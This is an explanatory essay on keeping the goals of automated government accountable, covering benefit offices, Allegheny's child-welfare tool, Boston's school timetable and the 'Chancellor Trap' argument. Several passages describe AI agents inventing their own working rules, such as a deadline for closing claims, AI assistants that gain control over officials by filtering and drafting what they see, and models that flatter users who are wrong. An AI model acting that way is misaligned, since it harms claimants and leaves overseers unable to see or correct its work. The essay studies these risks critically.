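# Keeping the goals of automated government accountable and open to challenge

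## Dividing direction from execution

In an automated government, software does work that officials used to do, such as checking applications, paying benefits or choosing whom to audit. Governments that adopt it often promise that people will still decide what the work is for. In a hypothetical benefit office that pays income support to people who earn less than a legal limit, several hundred caseworkers used to read the applications, chase missing payslips and decide the claims. The government replaces them with AI agents, which do the same work around the clock. A minister still decides whom the support is for, how to weigh quick payment against catching fraud, and what the office may never do, such as stopping a payment without notice. She tells the legislature that the agents only carry out her choices.

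The minister keeps direction and hands over execution. Direction means deciding which goals a public body pursues, how they rank and what limits apply in pursuing them. Execution means carrying out those goals case by case, whether a caseworker or software does it. A goal is the public purpose that a programme serves, which in this office is paying people what the law grants them. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention. For example, an agent might receive a claim, detect a missing payslip, write to the employer for it and then authorise the payment, whereas a chatbot that gives out opening hours is not an agent.

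In an older sense of the word, used by economists and political scientists, an "agent" is a person, firm or machine that carries out a task delegated by a principal. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, so the principal cannot tell just by looking whether the work matches the instruction. Much of public administration, including audits, inspections and annual reports, exists to deal with this problem.

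A benefit claim is decided at the end of a chain of such delegations. Voters choose a legislature, which passes an act that grants income support and leaves a minister to run it. The minister issues rules to officials, who know the files far better than she does. In the automated office, those officials buy, configure and supervise the AI agents that decide the claims. The minister is thus an agent of the legislature and a principal to her officials. Officials report to the minister, she answers to the legislature, and its members face the voters. Nobody can dismiss, promote or shame a program, so the people who set up and supervise the AI agents have to answer for the agents' decisions.

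### An old division of labour

Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar and later US president, separated politics from administration in *The Study of Administration* (1887). American parties were still handing out government posts as rewards, and Wilson wanted a professional civil service beyond their reach. He argued that politicians should set the tasks and broad plans of government but leave the detailed execution to administrators, without meddling with administrative offices. He still thought administrators should have a will of their own in choosing the means, rather than be passive instruments.

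The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished officials from political leaders by their responsibilities. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he said that an official's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously even when he has objected to it and thinks it wrong, while a political leader answers personally for what he does. Weber also described a difficulty with this division in *Economy and Society* (1922): the political master is an amateur facing experts, who protect their position by keeping what they know to themselves. The same book likens a mature bureaucracy to a machine, faster and more precise than earlier forms of administration.

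The modern slogan for this division comes from *Reinventing Government* (1992), in which David Osborne and Ted Gaebler urged governments to concentrate on "steering" and do less "rowing". They wanted governments to set policy and choose who would deliver it (steering), and to open the delivery itself (rowing) to competition among firms, charities and public agencies.

These writers all assumed that people would carry out the government's decisions. An official or a contractor can object, stall or resign. A minister who replaces them with software avoids that friction but also loses a check on her own power.

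### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The boldest promise comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced in April 2026 that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said that the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopted the technology. In August, ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gave the project's core principle as "human leads, AI enables", which leaves direction to people and execution to AI.

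Delivery has been modest so far. On 18 May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Two days later the government launched its first AI agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. Judging by The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), they mostly help staff. The customer-service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who deals with the customer. In September a ministerial council reviewed the first phase, which had consisted of training, surveying services and setting priorities. Ministries had submitted projects, but these would launch only in the next phase, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence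 and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their AI agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an AI agent that the public will use to reach government services from March 2027. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) still gives the 50% figure as a target and doesn't report the share reached so far. The government then named the first 17 companies and other partners to join FedAI, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), published two days after the Cabinet meeting.

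It is also unclear what would count as reaching 50%. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the figure is achievable if it means services in which AI assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thinks fully autonomous decisions in complex areas are much harder because of trust, governance and accountability. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's national committee, says in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* that agentic AI "does not replace people" but makes them more capable.

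The plan also extends beyond execution. In September the prime minister unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes it as 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. Ministers still decide, but a minister who gets a finished recommendation on every item is relying on AI for part of the direction as well. "Human leads" then describes who approves a decision more clearly than who does the thinking behind it. The chain of delegation also starts differently in the UAE, because the project's directives come from a president chosen by the rulers of the seven emirates, not by voters.

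The United States has published a count of its government's AI uses rather than a target. Most federal agencies must list their "AI use cases" every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. An entry can therefore be a chatbot, a model that looks for odd patterns in data or a tool for small satellites. Few readers would call all of these AI agents, and the number of entries doesn't show how many people each one affects. Agencies report routine office uses, such as drafting and summarising, as a group.

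The 2025 inventory, which OMB released in consolidated form in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register AI Analytics built from OMB's file, breaks them down by stage. The last row below is the total minus the entries in the four stages.

| Stage | Entries | Share of 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment (in development or acquisition) | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
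| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

So a little over a thousand uses were in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,818 "deployed or piloted", but that total is correct only if it includes the 338 entries with no stage as well as the pilots and deployments.

Estimates of growth also differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 entries in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 base of roughly 2,100. Some of the rise reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to reporting rather than actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased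 by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and, as Brookings points out, AI work by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 entries as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. Benefits processing accounts for 56 entries. At the Social Security Administration, the closest American counterpart to the imagined office, 17 of 33 uses support service delivery or benefits processing. Agencies often delegate to companies as well. Brookings found contractors involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed.

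This evidence suggests that ordinary practice in both countries is still behind the imagined office, though the UAE aims to match it by 2028.

### The claim and its four premises

The minister's assurance and the UAE's slogan both amount to the claim that a government can automate execution and leave direction with people. That claim is true, and useful to the people affected by the automation, only if four premises hold.

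1. Goals can be set apart from execution.
2. Those in charge can tell whether the machine pursues those goals.
3. Someone answers for the goals.
4. People affected can get the goals changed.

A goal can be separated from its execution only if stating the goal leaves no politically important decisions to make. Suppose the minister's policy is to pay eligible people promptly and to stop fraud. Somebody still has to decide how much suspicion justifies holding up a payment, and that may be an engineer whose choice is hidden in the design of the system. The minister also needs to check whether her policy is being carried out. Her weekly report might show that the office decided 95% of claims within three days, but she still wouldn't know whether the people it refused were ineligible.

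If goals can be separated from execution and the minister can check the AI agents' work, she controls the office. But even perfect control would not make her accountable to anyone. Suppose the agents wrongly stop payments to ten thousand households because she ranked savings above accuracy. Somebody then has to explain that ranking to a body that can question it and impose consequences, and blaming the system is not an adequate explanation.

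Winning an appeal against a decision may not change the goal behind it. A claimant may win while the ranking that produced the error stays the same, so a right to appeal, though valuable, would not satisfy the fourth premise. Even that right is hard to find in the American record. AI Analytics counts 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process, 78 with one in progress and 34 for which agencies said the requirement did not apply; for 317, agencies gave no answer. Some of those answers were not required, because OMB requires them only for high-impact uses in full deployment. But Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses in full deployment lacked some of the required information on managing risk.

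### The best case for the claim

Speed is the most obvious attraction. Each week of waiting for a benefit decision is hard on a family without income, and an AI agent can start reading the application as soon as it arrives. The UAE's November strategy includes a target of cutting the time government operations take by at least half, though there are no measured results yet.

AI agents could also make decisions more consistent. Two caseworkers given the same file may reach different answers because one is stricter or more tired than the other, so claimants in two towns can be treated differently under the same law. That unfairness shrinks if the agents apply one rule to the same facts everywhere, and when the minister raises the earnings limit on a Monday, every claim decided that day reflects the change. She could also have the system run through a thousand old files before the change takes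 effect to see who gains and who loses, which is hard to do with several hundred caseworkers. But systems built on language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the office would have to test them for consistency.

The argument with the most political force concerns officials who put their own preferences in place of the policy. If a minister's instruction passes through a head of department, a regional director and a team manager to a caseworker, and nine-tenths of what she intended survives each of the four handovers, the caseworker acts on about 66% of the original intention (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The numbers are invented, but they show how small losses at each handover can add up to a large one by the time the policy reaches the claimant, even if nobody deliberately undermines it. Software that applies the minister's rule directly to the claim removes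 most of these handovers, and so preserves more of her intention, provided that it is at least as faithful as the people it replaces.

Defenders of this view think it makes government more democratic, because voters can remove a minister but not a regional director who dislikes her policy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* opens with the complaint that the American bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and almost impossible to fire. It accepts that complaint, though its title warns against AI as the remedy. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested using AI to read executive orders and policy memos and keep the agencies' work in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Some of this is already happening. The Administration for Children and Families, a federal agency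 that funds social programmes, reported two tools that look for job descriptions and grants in conflict with the president's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. People will judge the tools by whether they support those orders, but the argument for obedience does not depend on what the orders say. A later president with the opposite policy could use the same tools to enforce it, and the private views of the staff would count for less under both presidents.

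## Where goals sit inside an automated system

The minister's instruction to pay eligible people promptly and stop fraud leaves some choices open, and whoever makes those choices helps set the goals. The first premise, that goals can be separated from execution, therefore depends on how much such instructions leave open and who makes the remaining choices.

### Facts, values and the front line

The American political scientist Herbert Simon gave the separation a philosophical basis in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He treated every decision as a conclusion drawn from both factual and value premises. A factual premise, such as "one in ten claims without a payslip turns out to be fraudulent", describes the world, and evidence can in principle show whether it is true. A value premise, such as "leaving a poor family unpaid is worse than paying an ineligible one", states what ought to happen,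 and evidence cannot prove it. Even if the minister knows how many frauds a stricter check would catch, she can't tell whether to introduce it until she decides how much the extra delays matter.

Simon wanted elected bodies to settle questions of value and administrators to settle questions of fact, where expertise counts. Proposals to let people vote on goals and leave the means to markets or machines rest on the same division. Simon knew the division was hard to maintain. Most goals are themselves means to something else (prompt payment matters because it keeps families fed), so an official who chooses a means is often choosing between values too. Legislatures also lack the time to settle every question of value in advance. Simon accepted that administrators would make some of these judgements and wanted them to be accountable for the ones they made.

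Michael Lipsky found such judgements at the bottom of the hierarchy. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. They have too many cases for the time available, so they develop routines for coping, and Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In the imagined benefit office, one caseworker might phone the employer before stopping a payment, while her colleague stops it first and phones afterwards. Their claimants are then subject to different fraud policies in practice, even though both caseworkers follow the same manual.

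### How discretion moved to the designers

Front-line officials lost much of this discretion when agencies brought in computers. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced where it went in two Dutch agencies, one of which awarded student grants. Its officials used to judge each applicant's talent and poverty, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

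The agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. In time most students entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear too.

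Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and the designers, lawyers and IT experts who turn the law into decision trees have the most influence over them. They define vague terms and decide which databases to link. The grant agency's designers, for example, built into the algorithm their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every student the rule covers, rather than only the files of one caseworker.

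The change also brought gains. Nobody's grant depended any longer on sewing or cars, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But consistency also has a drawback, as their other case shows. From 1990, cameras and a central collection agency replaced most of the police officers, prosecutors and judges who had handled speeding. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing could once get the fine reduced, but the new law set a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Politicians approved the legal changes and the spending on computers, but Bovens and Zouridis found that no explicit debate took place on whether the transformation was desirable.

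The separation of goals from execution works best for if/then laws like these. When a law sets a speed limit or an income limit, the legislature has already made most of the value judgements. Designers have much more to decide when a law requires officials to weigh several interests, or when a system makes predictions. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the 2002 argument to organisations that use data science to decide how to deploy resources and where to intervene. The designers of such systems have to work out much of the rule from past records.

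### What to predict, and from which data

A predictive system needs an objective, which is whatever its designers set it to predict, score or maximise. The objective may differ from the goal. Suppose the minister's goal is to stop fraud. The records don't show who intended to deceive the office, so the designers need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they can't measure. They could predict whether investigators will confirm an overpayment, but many overpayments are honest mistakes. They could predict criminal convictions, but these are rare and depend on whom prosecutors choose to charge. Or they could predict how much money the office will recover, but then the system will be more likely to flag claimants who can repay. All three objectives are compatible with the minister's goal, but each would flag different people.

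Public bodies often find it hard to say what counts as success. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months observing a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. They argue that the difficulty arises because public-sector outcomes such as need or risk are poorly and inconsistently defined, and because a person's circumstances can change several times.

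In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores a family when a caller to the county's hotline alleges child neglect. (State law already requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect.) The county wants to protect children from harm, but much harm never enters a database, so the tool instead estimates the probability that the county will remove the child and place them in foster care within two years. Removal is the county's own decision, so this measure reflects the county's conduct as well as the parents'. If a high score leads to an investigation that ends in removal, the removal counts as a correct prediction.

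The county could have chosen differently. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research that consistently finds child-welfare algorithms focus on the risk of maltreatment and overlook families' strengths. Some tools used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict risk, when they could have assessed whether the caseworkers' help was effective. The county also chooses how to use a prediction. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the screening tool with another of the county's risk models, Hello Baby, which supports three tiers of early help for families. A high score can lead to an investigation under the screening tool and to an offer of services under Hello Baby.

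The designers then had to decide which records to use. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the tool by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, used county data on referrals from 2010 to 2014 and the model's weights from 2021. The data held roughly 800 variables, including some from jail, juvenile-probation and behavioural-health records. The developers had trained the model to maximise AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

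The tool's accuracy score was 0.739, and it fell only to 0.737 when Gerchick's team retrained the tool without juvenile-probation records. But 27% of referrals of Black households involved someone with a probation record, compared with 9% of other referrals. The team got the same 0.737 after removing every variable that recorded whether a family member had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent can do nothing to change these variables. Since the model works about equally well with or without them, accuracy can't be the basis for deciding whether a family's past should count against it. The developers described a cut-off they used in selecting variables as "rather arbitrary".

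### What one mistake is worth

A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a case. In an invented example, a benefit office has 100,000 claims, 2,000 of which contain a serious overpayment. Its system gives every claim a score, and the engineers can choose between two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
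| Claims flagged for investigation | 5,000 | 15,000 | +10,000 |
| Overpayments caught | 1,000 | 1,600 | +600 |
| Overpayments missed | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |
| Claimants wrongly flagged | 4,000 | 13,400 | +9,400 |

Setting B catches 600 more overpayments than setting A but leads to 9,400 more wrongful investigations. Let *m* be the harm of missing one overpayment and *w* the harm of one wrongful investigation. B is the better choice only if 600*m* is greater than 9,400*w*, which means *m* must be more than about 15.7 times *w*. Nobody voted on how to weigh these harms, but an office that chooses B treats one missed overpayment as worse than about 16 wrongful investigations, and an office that chooses A treats it as less bad than that.

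Comparing the thresholds in money still requires a value judgement about which harms to count. If an investigation takes $50 of staff time, the 10,000 extra investigations cost $500,000, or about $833 for each extra overpayment caught. B then pays for itself if the average overpayment is larger than $833. But this calculation leaves out the harm to the families investigated. If the office counts $200 of harm for each of the 9,400 wrongful investigations, the cost rises to nearly $4,000 per extra overpayment caught, and A may well look better. The staffing budget can also determine the threshold. An office with only enough investigators for 5,000 cases will set it at A, whatever the minister thinks about fraud.

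In Allegheny, the effect of the thresholds depends on a less obvious choice to judge the whole household by its highest score. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children's records in the data used to test the model. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child in the referral is under 16, an investigation follows unless a supervisor overrides it. The ACLU team gives the example of a hypothetical family whose three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the whole family counts as high-risk because of the eldest.

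Only about 15% of individual records have scores of 18 to 20. But the household rule would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size, so the number of children doesn't explain the gap. The county could have shown its staff the score of the child named in the call, or all three scores. The audit is limited because it mostly covers an older version of the tool and the county didn't respond to requests for comment.

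Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, estimated that the county's introduction of the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions about which calls to investigate. Two of the three had helped to build the tool. Their result is consistent with the audit, because the tool may have narrowed the gap that screeners produced without it, even though a different household rule or set of records would have narrowed it further. Neither study shows that 18 is the right threshold, because that depends on how one weighs a child left in danger against a family investigated without cause.

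The public had little say in the goals of one county's automated tool. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's official documents, which describe six community meetings about the project. People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters assured them that it used only data the county already had. The paper argues that procurement had ruled out real participation.

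### Who comes first

When a service is scarce, designers also have to decide who gets it first. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common rules. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, until the places run out. Weighted shares reserve a fixed percentage of places for each category. Suppose 100 families and 300 single adults need housing and the city has 80 places. Under a strict ranking with families at the top, 80% of families get a place and no single adult does. If the city instead reserves 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, 56% of families and 8% of single adults get one. Both rules give families priority, so a minister who asks only for that has not yet chosen between them.

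The two rules also produce different results in a shortage. Moon and Guha applied them to shelter data from a large North American city, again with families ahead of single adults. Neither rule mentions refugees, but refugees were more likely than other people to be in the family category. With housing for only 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. That gap is only about one percentage point, but it gives refugees a 26% better chance of getting a home. Weighted shares of 70% and 30% reduce that advantage to 13%.

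Under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting a place can become extremely large as places run out, because one group's chances fall towards zero before the other's. Under weighted shares, the ratio stays almost constant until some category has all the places it needs. A budget cut can therefore change how a ranking system treats two groups even if nobody changes the code. The weighted rule isn't obviously fairer, since it houses some single adults while families are still waiting. Moon and Guha also chose the 70/30 weights arbitrarily and modelled a single round of allocation, whereas real agencies combine several rules with staff judgement. Their calculation still shows that "the neediest first" leaves an important political choice to whoever writes the rule.

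### Instructions, permissions and sub-goals

A scoring system has a threshold that somebody can look up, but with AI agents, part of the same choice is made in written instructions. Suppose the benefit office instructs its agents to "resolve claims promptly and verify anything suspicious". The language model behind each agent has to interpret "suspicious" for each claim, and its interpretation depends partly on how a private company trained it. If an engineer adds "when in doubt, hold the payment", she is making the same kind of choice as between settings A and B, but there are no numbers to show the ratio.

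Tool permissions, which determine what an agent can do in the office's systems, matter just as much. An office might let its agents suspend a payment on their own but require an official's approval to restore it. An agent can then suspend a payment in seconds, but the claimant has to wait for an official to review the case before it resumes. The office will err against claimants even if its written policy treats wrongly stopping a payment as no less serious than wrongly making one. IT staff may treat this as a routine security setting and never show it to the minister.

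Agents also set their own sub-goals, the intermediate tasks for carrying out an instruction. An agent told to clear a backlog might decide to write to employers for missing payslips and close any claim if the employer doesn't reply within seven days. That deadline determines who loses income support, but neither the minister nor the engineer wrote it, and the same agent might allow ten days another time. The office can forbid this by writing a rule for every situation, but it would then be back to decision trees like the Dutch grant agency's and lose much of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

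### Boston's school bells

The designers of a new school timetable in Boston had an unusually clear objective, but their work led to a revolt. The city's public schools wanted to spend less on buses and change when schools started. Research showed that starting before 8 a.m. harms teenagers' learning, and white pupils were more likely than others to have the popular start times between 8 and 9 a.m. In 2017 the district held an open competition, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, the team's algorithm searched a huge number of possible timetables in about thirty minutes, while staff had taken weeks to do the job. Its goals were later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, lower costs and a fairer spread of popular start times.

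It succeeded by those measures. Under the old timetable, at most 39% of any racial group had the popular slot, and under the new one about 54% of every major group would have it. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that the district could now estimate the cost of any policy change, its effect on equity and the number of pupils affected. The district had also consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff, partly through 17 community meetings.

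The school committee approved the change in December 2017, to take effect the following autumn. The plan would have moved the start times of 84% of schools, some from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and many worried about childcare, sleep and their own working hours. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 spoke against the plan at a committee meeting. The city soon dropped the new times. It kept the algorithm's bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

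Some of the opposition to the plan may have come from privileged families defending their advantage. MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* describes a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15%. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil-rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer households had less flexibility to adapt to it. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, members of the Boston Education Justice Alliance objected to the lack of transparency and wanted the district to begin with respect for families.

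The objective gave too little weight to stability, which many families valued highly. The consultation hadn't revealed this because it never showed people how their own children's days would change. The essay in The Regulatory Review suggests that the team could have rerun the algorithm with more weight on stability, though this would have made the timetable less equitable. How to weigh stability against equity was a political choice, but the district left it to the design of the algorithm until the timetable came out.

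### When code opens values to debate

Defenders of automation reasonably reply that officials have always made these trade-offs, usually where nobody could examine them. Nobody could have calculated a ratio of 16 to 1 for several hundred caseworkers who each had a private idea of what looked suspicious. With a written objective and a numerical threshold, the minister can calculate the ratio and defend her choice in public. Gerchick's team could also remove juvenile probation from a model and measure the effect, which is impossible with a caseworker's memory.

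Boston's experience partly supports the reply. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) observed that the algorithm "fueled the conflict and made the choices stark", and that few parents had thought about the link between start times and teenagers' sleep before then. The Globe later used the MIT team's data for an interactive article that let readers explore the trade-offs, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, but the city had already abandoned the plan by then.

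Whether code helps debate therefore depends on what the government publishes and when. Before the government commits itself, people need to see the objective, the threshold and the likely effects on families like theirs, and someone with the power to change the design has to take part in the argument. Bovens and Zouridis made a similar proposal in 2002, calling for a review of how software would translate each new law, so that parliament could correct it, and for agencies to publish their decision trees online. Boston's parents saw the effects late, but they could read a start time and protest to a committee. Families in Allegheny were in a weaker position, since many may not have known that the tool existed, and the audit that exposed its household rule appeared almost seven years after the tool was launched.

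The reply also works better for some systems than for others. The rules in a decision tree are written out, so a critic can read them. A trained model has an explicit objective, but nobody could tell from "maximise AUC" that a teenager's old probation record will count against a younger sibling. Finding that out takes data and expertise. So the first premise is roughly true of a fixed speeding fine, where the legislature has made most of the value choices, but much less true of a risk score. It is weakest for AI agents that make up working rules as they go. If an agent invents a seven-day deadline, the deadline won't appear in any published instruction, and the office may find it only by reviewing claims the agent has already closed.

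## Whether those in charge can see what is done in their name

The benefit office can find an improvised seven-day deadline only by reading closed claims, and the minister will hear of it only if whoever reads them tells her. She has full legal authority over the deadline and could quickly abolish it if she knew it existed. The verification gap is the difference between what a principal formally controls and what they can check. The second premise, that those in charge can tell whether the machine pursues their goals, holds only where this gap is small.

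Ministers have never been able to see everything done in their name, since none of them could read the files of several hundred caseworkers. AI agents can narrow this gap because they can log every step they take. But ministers' offices now have far fewer people to read those logs, and software increasingly prepares the summaries and reports from which a minister would learn that something was wrong.

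### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a ruler can lose practical control of a government while keeping every formal power. Niu draws on imperial China, where the emperor had the final say but couldn't read everything officials sent him from across a large territory. The people who sorted his reading, drafted his replies and controlled how he judged performance could govern in his place. Niu expects AI systems that do this work for today's decision-makers to gain the same kind of control.

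At the Tang court, power went to the people who handled the documents. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the civil service could. Over time these messengers began to choose which reports the emperor saw first, so they could influence his decisions without always having to falsify anything. For example, they could hold back news of a famine until he had approved a military campaign.

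An AI assistant that answers a minister's questions from her department's files typically converts the question and the documents into lists of numbers, measures how close each document's numbers are to the question's, and passes only the few closest documents to the language model that writes the answer. Suppose the minister asks how the fraud checks are going. The assistant may retrieve the statistics on recovered money and miss the letters from families whose payments stopped, because the letters are about rent and food rather than fraud. Nobody has hidden the letters, but the minister never sees a list of what the search left out.

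The secretaries of the Ming court gained their influence by drafting replies for the emperor. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself, but this left him with more paperwork than he could handle. Secretaries eventually began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own answer, but rejecting it meant working through the case again, so he usually approved it. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor puts ministers in much the same position by giving them a finished recommendation on every subject. Well-written drafts are also hard to distrust. Niu cites tests of leading AI tools for legal research that found invented or false content at rates of roughly 17% to 33%, though providers had claimed to have eliminated it. A lawyer can catch such errors only by looking up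 the sources, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Niu's oldest example is about the signals a ruler uses to judge performance. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. After that, officials were afraid to contradict him. Niu compares this to training language models on human ratings, because a model can earn high ratings by agreeing with users who are wrong. The comparison is loose, because raters can also reward a model for correcting them. Ordinary performance targets are a closer match. If the minister rewards the office for deciding claims within three days, the office can meet the target by refusing every incomplete claim on the second day, and the figures in her weekly report will improve.

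Niu argues that control shifts to whoever prepares a decision, because accepting their work is easier than checking it. A machine could therefore gain control without wanting power. Some rulers resisted this shift. In the late seventeenth century, the Kangxi emperor had selected officials send him sealed reports directly, so that he could compare them with the regular bureaucracy's account.

### Fewer recorded failures

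Niu also tests one implication of the argument on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as its administration becomes more digital. Niu takes the failures from the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports and other public sources, and measures digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index. Niu also uses the Human Capital Index, a separate measure of education and skills, to test whether a skilled population goes with a larger AI workforce. Both tests compare each country with itself over time, with capacity measured one year before the outcome.

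| Outcome | Capacity measure | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce with AI skills (log) | Human capital | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

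The UN's indices run from 0 to 1. The linear model implies that when the online-services index rises by 0.1, the chance of any recorded incident the following year falls by about ten percentage points, but this estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The logit model, which works with odds, implies that the same rise cuts the odds of a recorded incident by nearly half. That estimate is significant at the 5% level, but it is based on only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others.

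Online services have no clear relation to the number of incidents per person. Niu takes this as a sign that digital administration affects whether failures surface, rather than how many there are once they do. Niu says the model behind this result covers only years with a recorded incident, but it has the same 80 observations as the linear model, so it may also include the years without one.

Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and accepts that it can't rule out the alternative that more capable states are simply safer. A government that fixes its failures can have the same clean record as one that conceals them. In response, Niu points to the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which highly digitised administrations wrongly pursued benefit recipients for long periods before the scale of the harm became public. These cases show that a clean record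 can hide serious harm, but two cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

Other explanations fit the numbers too. The database depends on what journalists cover, and their interest in AI can change for reasons unrelated to public administration. Niu allows for a steady trend over the years, which can't capture a sudden jump in AI use or press attention. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the annual panel contains less information than 80 independent observations would. The outcome also includes incidents at private companies, such as self-driving car crashes, which better online government services are unlikely to keep out of the news. The panel therefore adds little to Niu's case, which depends mainly on how much effort it takes to check a summary or a draft.

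### What human reviewers catch

Governments usually try to close the gap by having a person review the machine's output. Spatola observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that this safeguard is quickly becoming the default in American policy, from the White House's national AI framework to state legislation. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require meaningful human input. Green concluded that these policies rely on oversight that people, on the available evidence, perform poorly.

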